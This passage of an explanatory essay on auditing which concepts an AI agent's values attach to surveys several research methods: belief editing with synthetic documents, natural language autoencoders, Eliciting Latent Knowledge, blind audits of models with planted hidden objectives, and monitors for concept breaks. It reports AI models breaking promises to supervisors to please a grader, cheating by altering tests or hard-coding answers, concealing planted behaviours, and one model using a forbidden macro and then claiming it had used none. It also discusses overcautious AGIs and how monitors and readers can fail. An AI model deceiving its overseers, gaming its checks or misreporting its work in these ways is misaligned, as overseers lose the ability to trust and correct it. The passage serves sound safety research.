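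ACE produced two candidates in a game where the researchers already knew of two. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily test how well it works with less obvious rivals. The paper also doesn't report how often an agent trained on the true reward would get the coin in these levels, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures were due to monsters and lava.

The experiment gives little evidence that such an algorithm could warn that a concept will break. ACE found the rival concepts by examining levels where the coin was already away from the wall. To do the same for flourishing, it would need scenes where people flourish without saying the words, or say them while miserable. Armstrong's team calls success in one test environment a good start and expects later versions to choose between the candidates without human help.

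### Changing what a model believes

The fourth step of the check requires a way to teach an agent new facts. For language models, researchers can use synthetic document fine-tuning. They have one model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that treat a claim as true, then train the model they are studying on these documents.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to separate what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards from what the model's developers want. These two concepts usually coincide in training. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

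They made two copies of each version. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, in a situation where keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

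| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise mainly when it expected the grader to reward honesty. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was also close to its rate before it trained on any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

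Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The two sets of preferences had to conflict because models also infer preferences that the documents don't mention. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported European law, and adopted the style.

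For most of its tests, the team used harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. If p is how often a model makes a choice when it believes the grader favors it, and q is how often it does so when it believes the grader opposes it, the effect of the belief is

gap = log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ q / (1 − q) ]

The team prefers this formula to the plain difference p − q, which can't grow much when one of the rates is near 0 or 100%. On the broken promises, the formula gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the late version wasn't simply more responsive to anything it had read about people's preferences.

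The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, which is plausible because that model had learned its preference least well. The team also used the method to compare two ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in one ordinary model and 86 in its cheating version. In the other pair, it was 2 in the ordinary model and 15 in the cheating version.

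This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to the full check. It separates two rival concepts by changing a model's beliefs, measures the effect, and compares stages of training. The comparison matters because an inspector who saw only the early version would have found a much weaker dependence on the grader. However, the experiment measured behavior instead of a value estimate, and all the o3 versions came from one training run. A result of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the team had to revise its documents many times before they worked reliably, and models that could state the new belief when asked did not always use it in a task.

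### How close is this to a conceptual revision?

How well such an experiment works depends on how deeply the model believes the documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims of varying plausibility on Llama 3.3 70B. They checked whether the model used each claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally as it represents true facts. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

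Most beliefs learned from synthetic documents held up when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. One model, taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

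This is a problem for the fourth step, because a conceptual revision often contradicts something basic, as phlogiston was to eighteenth-century chemistry. But unlike an implanted falsehood, a true revision will be supported by everything else the agent learns. A real discovery may therefore change an agent's values more than a test with false documents would suggest.

Putting the facts in the prompt works less well. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up beliefs from a prompt when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models on documents that match the facts in their prompts helped somewhat, but the models still gave up the beliefs after repeated objections.

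Even extensive training on documents may not affect what a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior, because it helps developers find flaws. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving in other ways if it later learned to cheat, but they did not.

A deeply held new belief is also different from a new concept. The documents that Højmark and colleagues used changed what o3 believed about the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, but not its concepts of them. The team chose these concepts because any capable model should already have them, and warns that the method may give meaningless results if the concepts in the documents don't match the model's own.

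A closer test would make an agent split a concept that it values. Researchers could train an agent that knows nothing about the two kinds of jade, reward it for collecting jade, and only then teach it the difference. This would show what happens to the agent's values when the concept splits. But researchers could run this test only on distinctions that people already understand, so they couldn't test the agent on future discoveries.

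### Noticing a break as it happens

For revisions that nobody foresees, programmers could monitor the agent's thoughts as it works. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect edge cases, meaning situations in which an AGI's learned concepts and preferences stop working properly. It could watch for several signs:

- A Thought Assessor becomes uncertain, and its predictions cover a wide range.
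- Thought Assessors diverge in ways they never did before.
- The error in the predicted reward switches back and forth between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of one plan.
- The world model settles on an interpretation that it rates as very improbable.

In *Conservatism in Neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes distinguishes confusion from conflict. An AGI is confused when two parts of its world model that have both been reliable make opposite predictions. It is conflicted when a plan combines something it values highly with something it strongly dislikes, such as saving several lives by killing one person. Confusion may be a sign that the AGI's ontology is about to change, or it may reflect a minor misunderstanding, for example about proteins. Byrnes therefore suggests paying most attention to confusion about concepts that are critical for safety, such as corrections from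 a supervisor.

Noticing an edge case is easier than understanding one. The programmers built the Thought Assessors, so they know what the outputs mean and can see that two of them disagree without knowing what the AGI is thinking about. To find that out, they would have to interpret activity in an enormous world model that nobody has labeled. People can look at the picture when an image classifier is uncertain, but there may be no picture to look at when an AGI is thinking about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

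A monitor of this kind could also miss the failure in the flourishing example. If an AGI values the words, a plan to make everyone recite them may seem good to it and cause no confusion or conflict. The monitor might also fail to trigger if a concept changed in many small steps, each unsurprising on its own. When the monitor does work, it can give some warning, because an AGI has to think of a plan before carrying it out.

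### What to do about an edge case

The simplest response is for the AGI to treat any doubtful plan as a bad one. Suppose a plan has three parts, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3. If the AGI averages them, the plan is worth 0.4 and looks attractive. If it uses the lowest value instead, the plan is worth −0.3, and the AGI rejects it, as it would any plan with a negative part.

An AGI with this rule might reject everything. Byrnes doesn't consider that dangerous in itself, unless the AGI is in charge of an emergency such as a burning airplane. An overcautious AGI that acted occasionally could still do useful work, such as helping to design a safer successor. But if it never got anything done, its programmers would probably make it less cautious until it did, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough.

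Another response is to pause the AGI and have people decide. The programmers would work out what it was thinking about and assign a value themselves. If the AGI was conflicted, they could suppress one side of the conflict and see what it thought next, then rewind and suppress the other side. They would reinforce whichever result they preferred. Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with so many edge cases, or that interpretability tools would be good enough.

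Byrnes also considers an AGI that wants to ask for guidance, as a helpful person would. It could use all its intelligence to recognize doubtful cases and explain them clearly. But this safeguard depends on the values it is supposed to protect, because "ask my supervisor when in doubt" is also made of learned concepts that can break. For example, the supervisor might be drunk or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question.

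Alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such an AGI would tend to correct itself, because an AGI that wants to be helpful will want to change its own values in ways people would approve of. Byrnes is uncertain but leans pessimistic, because if the AGI's idea of what it means for people to want something begins to drift, it will use the altered idea to judge whether its values need correcting.

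## What tools would a trustworthy check need?

One reason nobody has carried out the full six-step check is that some of the tools don't exist. A trustworthy check would need five things that are missing or unfinished:

1. A tool that finds the concepts a value estimate depends on, including concepts that nobody has named.
2. A tool that recognizes a concept after further training, or in another network.
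3. A tool that traces the value of a plan to the outcome that makes the plan attractive.
4. A measure of how often the check is wrong.
5. A way to keep the results up to date while the agent goes on learning.

### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and someone still has to label the features from a sparse autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by having a language model describe the model's internal activity in English. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a pattern of activity from one layer and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the pattern. The team scores the reconstruction much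 as McGrath and colleagues scored their chess probes, with 1 for a perfect result. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can do well on this score without being readable English. In some early runs, they turned into garbled text while the score went up. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalizes the verbalizer for moving away from that style.

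The method can find concepts that nobody would have tested for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

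The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. A statement is more reliable if it concerns a general theme rather than a detail, or if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes a study in which nearly every description included something the surrounding text contradicted.

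Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify a pattern, but not that the description is true. Suppose a coin and a wall always appear together. The reconstructor can then rebuild the pattern for both from the words "a long wall", so the verbalizer can leave out the coin without making the reconstruction worse.

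The two copies might also develop a private code. Dingeto tests for this by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

The main gap for checking values is that a description covers whatever helps reconstruction, whether or not it affects the value estimate. A better tool would change one statement in the description, rebuild the pattern, and measure how the critic's estimate changes. The team has done this with behavior rather than value estimates. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description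 and added the difference between the two rebuilt patterns to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain output.

### A reader that tells people what they would believe

Any tool that translates an agent's concepts into human terms faces a deeper problem. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, described it in 2021 and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge. In the Center's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's world model might represent the theft even though the camera image looks normal.

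Suppose the programmers train a second network, the reader, to answer "Is the diamond there?" from the AI's internal activity, using people's answers as labels. The reader could learn to report what the AI represents or to predict what a person would say after looking at the camera image. If people label 1,000 scenes and a fake picture fools them in 10, the first kind of reader's answers differ from 10 labels, and the second kind's match them all. Training therefore favors the reader that repeats people's mistakes. If people label only scenes where they can't be wrong, both readers score perfectly, and which one training produces depends on inductive biases, as it did with the coin and the wall.

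The same could happen with a reader that looks for manipulation in an agent's plans. It might learn to report whether a reviewer would notice any.

Researchers have proposed several answers:

- **Better labels.** AI assistants could help people notice the fake picture. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but a more capable AI may know things that people can't check even with help.
- **Simpler or faster readers.** Training could penalize complicated readers, in the hope that translating is easier than simulating a person. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translation may be the harder task, and the AI may already contain a model of people that the reader can use.
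- **Consistency.** The programmers could check whether the reader's answers to related questions agree. A simulated person's answers might agree just as well.
- **No human labels.** A natural language autoencoder learns from reconstruction instead.

The Center tested proposals by looking for a conceivable case in which they would fail, and it found one for each of the first three. Those three might still work in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the fourth could give honest descriptions even of a dishonest model, because training rewards the verbalizer for conveying everything in the pattern. But descriptions have to be short, so the verbalizer will leave out details that hardly affect reconstruction, and the theft could be one of them. Its initial training on summaries also teaches it to describe what is explicit in the text.

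Natural latents guarantee that some concepts have a translation, but they don't provide a method of finding it. Byrnes suggests building a huge world model that people can read, then looking for parts of an AGI's world model with the same structure. The readable model could start from Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of concepts, in which a word with ten meanings has ten separate entries. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to work but would be extremely valuable if it did. The last post in Byrnes's series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, revised in January 2026, still lists as an open problem how to prove anything at all about what the parts of a learned world model mean.

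### The same concept in another network

A concept is easiest to follow through training when only its encoding changes. In that case, Duan's method of matching old and new activity already repairs most damaged probes. Recognizing that a concept is new or has split is harder.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on the activity of four language models at once, using the same text for all four. The autoencoder had to reconstruct each model's activity from a shared list of features, so researchers need to label that list only once. To add a fifth model, they keep the list fixed and learn a linear map from the shared features to the new model's activity. They then train a second autoencoder on the activity the map fails to reconstruct, to find features that the other models lack.

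To test the method, Wu and Che planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two new models. The second autoencoder ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. They also retrained two existing methods for one of the models, and neither ranked the planted objective first. But the linear maps did not explain 59% of the variation in one model's activity and 73% in the other's, so the shared list covers less than half of what these models represent.

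A match between features also doesn't prove that two networks share a concept. The shared features come from the original four models, and the map shows only what tends to be active in the fifth model when those features are active. If honesty and not getting caught always go together in the text, the map could match one model's "honesty" with another's "not getting caught". To tell them apart, someone has to supply text in which one occurs without the other.

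Researchers could use the same method to detect a conceptual revision by treating an agent's early checkpoints (saved versions) as the originals and a later one as the new model. Suppose the old feature for jade has an activity of 1 for both minerals, and the later network has a pattern a for jadeite and b for nephrite. If both minerals are equally common, the best map turns "jade" into the average, (a + b)/2. The part it can't rebuild is

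(a − b)/2 for jadeite, and −(a − b)/2 for nephrite

A leftover feature that is active only when jade is present would suggest that the concept had split. The programmers would then know where to look, though not how the agent's values had divided. Wu and Che compared separately trained language models, so nobody knows how well such a comparison would work on successive versions of one agent.

### Values inside a plan

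Suppose an agent plans to fetch a key, open a chest and take out a gem. Its value estimate at the first step covers the whole plan. A tool for tracing value would change one expected outcome in the plan, such as what is in the chest, and measure how much the estimate falls.

The Sokoban experiments showed that researchers can find and change a plan inside a network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it completed a rhyme. At the end of a first line about grabbing a carrot, descriptions of the model's activity already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced everything about the rabbit in those descriptions with the equivalent for a mouse, and added the resulting change to the model's activity. After this edit, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some lines were clumsy, so the edit may not have created a complete new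 plan.

These experiments measured what the network did, not how much it valued each part of the plan. Values are harder to trace because agents also store them for the intermediate steps towards a goal. Byrnes gives the example of a to-do list, which starts to seem attractive in itself after it has helped a person get something they value a few times. In Byrnes's account, the brain's learning algorithm has no separate label for things wanted only as a means. Researchers would therefore have to combine a tracing tool with a devaluation test.

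### How often is the check wrong?

Suppose one agent in 20 has a misplaced value, and a check catches 90% of these agents but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 agents, it will flag 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only about a third of the flagged agents are faulty. Programmers who didn't know the false-alarm rate might retrain many good agents or learn to ignore the check.

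False alarms are a problem. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless decoys with faulty models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors at first flagged all three decoys and classified only one of five models correctly.

Small tests also leave much uncertainty. Wu and Che's six successes in six runs are encouraging, but a method that works only 61% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all six independent runs.

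To measure error rates, researchers need many agents whose values they already know. In CoinRun, they could make them like this:

1. Separate the coin from the wall, and reward some agents for reaching the coin and others for reaching the wall.
2. Train all of them on ordinary levels, where the coin is beside the wall, until they play equally well. By the arithmetic of the delta rule, this should leave their attachments mostly unchanged, because the reward already matches their predictions.
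3. Confirm each critic's attachment on levels that the auditors will never see.
4. Give the agents to the auditors in random order, without saying how many are faulty.
5. Count the correct answers, misses and false alarms.

The third step is necessary because a real critic isn't a simple weighted sum, and the second step could change its values in unexpected ways.

### Blind audits of language models

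Researchers have run similar audits on language models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a model with a hidden objective to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training. The intended concept was a good answer, and the planted proxy was a high-scoring one.

The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like including chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, like not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Four teams of people investigated it without knowing what the researchers had planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that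 three of the four found the hidden objective.

A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so later studies have used AI agents as auditors. In one, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training documents, but failed with one that was not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a natural language autoencoder that had never been trained on those documents. Some of these agents discovered that the model knowingly exploited errors in reward models. Sparse autoencoders had shown agents separate features, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those features.

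This is the most relevant success so far, because the auditors found the underlying concept and not just its symptoms. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have inherited some knowledge of the fictional study. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models.

AuditBench tests auditing tools on a larger scale. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

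| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many machine-written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus edits to the model's activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the network's internals helped less than the best tools that didn't. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

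The investigator sometimes had the evidence but failed to use it, so a tool can look good on its own and still not improve an audit. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Average success also ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers trained the models. The researchers warn that behaviors planted on purpose may be easier to find than those that develop by accident. This matters for checks on values because programmers don't usually attach reward to the wrong concept on purpose.

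### Designs that are easier to inspect

Designers could also build agents that are easier to check. In a concept-based policy, one network answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "Is the paddle above the middle?" A second network receives only those answers, as ones and zeros, and chooses an action. This leaves little room for the concept leakage that can affect concept slots that carry more information.

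Someone has to choose the questions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that picks a small set from a longer list. It looks for concepts that distinguish situations in which the same action would have different values. Let ε be the largest such difference between any two situations that the chosen concepts can't tell apart. The paper proves that, with perfect answers to the questions,

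loss of value compared with the best policy ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

This guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. If γ is 0.9 and each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, but the limit on the loss is 200ε. That limit reaches 10 when ε is 0.05, so the guarantee is not useful at or above that value.

In practice, missing concepts and wrong answers lower an agent's performance by varying amounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, an agent that balanced a pole with only two concepts scored at most 38. With three concepts and 95% accurate answers, it scored 77, but 85% accuracy limited it to 43. In a small grid world with a key and a door, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93. These are simple tasks with at most a few hundred candidate concepts, so the loss could be much larger for an agent in the real world.

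If the coin is always beside the wall, the algorithm has no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. The design does give programmers a short list of concepts, and they could notice that "wall" is on it and "coin" isn't. But this check is possible only because the design prevents the agent from using any concept outside the list, including useful ones that people haven't thought of.

A less restrictive design keeps the world model and the value function in separate modules, as in the brain-like picture. Every attachment then has to pass through the connection between them, so inspectors know where to look. They can also change a value without changing what the agent knows. But the concepts in the world model still have no labels, so most of the difficulty remains.

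### Can inspection keep up?

Byrnes supports research on interpretability but warns against depending on it. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives four reasons:

1. People may never understand some parts of a brain-like AGI, just as a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned tricks that are hard to describe.
2. Even if careful study can explain one entry in the world model, there will be millions.
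3. The AGI keeps learning, so its concepts and desires keep changing.
4. If careful programmers keep pausing their AGI to study it, a less careful company will overtake them.

Researchers who rely more on interpretability can point to cases where it has already helped. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a kind of programming shortcut) although its instructions prohibited macros, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The autoencoders' descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in writing. Inspectors found this without understanding the whole network.

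That partly answers the first two objections. A check on values needs to examine only the concepts that strongly affect the value estimate, and AI investigators can do much of the reading. Wu and Che's shared features could also save researchers from relabeling features for each model. But AuditBench shows that AI investigators often fail to recognize the significance of what they read, and the concepts that matter most could be among the hardest to understand.

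Nobody has a tested answer to the third objection. Suppose a full check takes 8 hours and its results stay valid for 24 hours of learning. If the programmers pause the AGI for each check, it spends a quarter of its time paused, which is the competitive disadvantage that Byrnes describes. They could study a frozen copy while the original keeps working, but then every warning would come 8 hours late. A quick monitor could run all the time and trigger a full check when something changes, such as the share of activity that old features can't explain. But the monitor would have to stay accurate, and frozen probes often don't.

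The fourth objection is about incentives as much as technology. Companies might not use even a very good check unless the tools become cheaper or rules require every company to run the same checks.

### After a failed check

If a check finds that value has become attached to the wrong concept, programmers can retrain the agent in situations that separate the rival concepts, but this may make the agent pass the check without correcting the value. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess their planted behaviors, the models confessed much less but still had the behaviors. Programmers should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them only to judge the result.

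The programmers could also reset the value by hand. If the critic puts a weight of 0 on the coin and 10 on the wall, changing the weights to 10 and 0 corrects the attachment and leaves the total at 10, so more training on ordinary levels won't undo it. But if they only remove the wall's weight, the total falls to 0 while the reward is still 10. With equal learning rates, training will then raise both weights to 5, restoring half the mistake.

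Resetting a value is harder in a real network, where the patterns for different concepts overlap. Suppose a linear critic gives the wall a value of 10, and the arrows for the wall and the coin have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. If the programmers remove the wall's direction from the critic's weights, much as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature, they also lower the coin's value by 10 × cos 60° = 5. The programmers would have to measure and correct such side effects.

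Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* depends on an edit of this kind. Byrnes thinks the target should be a single concept in the world model, not a long definition that the AGI has to put together in several steps. It should also have recognizable examples, which is one reason for choosing human flourishing. The thought "I am being helpful" would be harder to find, because the programmers would have to identify a time when the AGI was sincerely being helpful. They couldn't tell this from its actions, since an AGI with bad motives might act the same way.

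If the programmers let the AGI's old values fade and it learns to value steps toward flourishing, it could later decide to pursue those steps at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes hopes it won't, because a step usually gets less value than the goal it serves, but he doesn't know.
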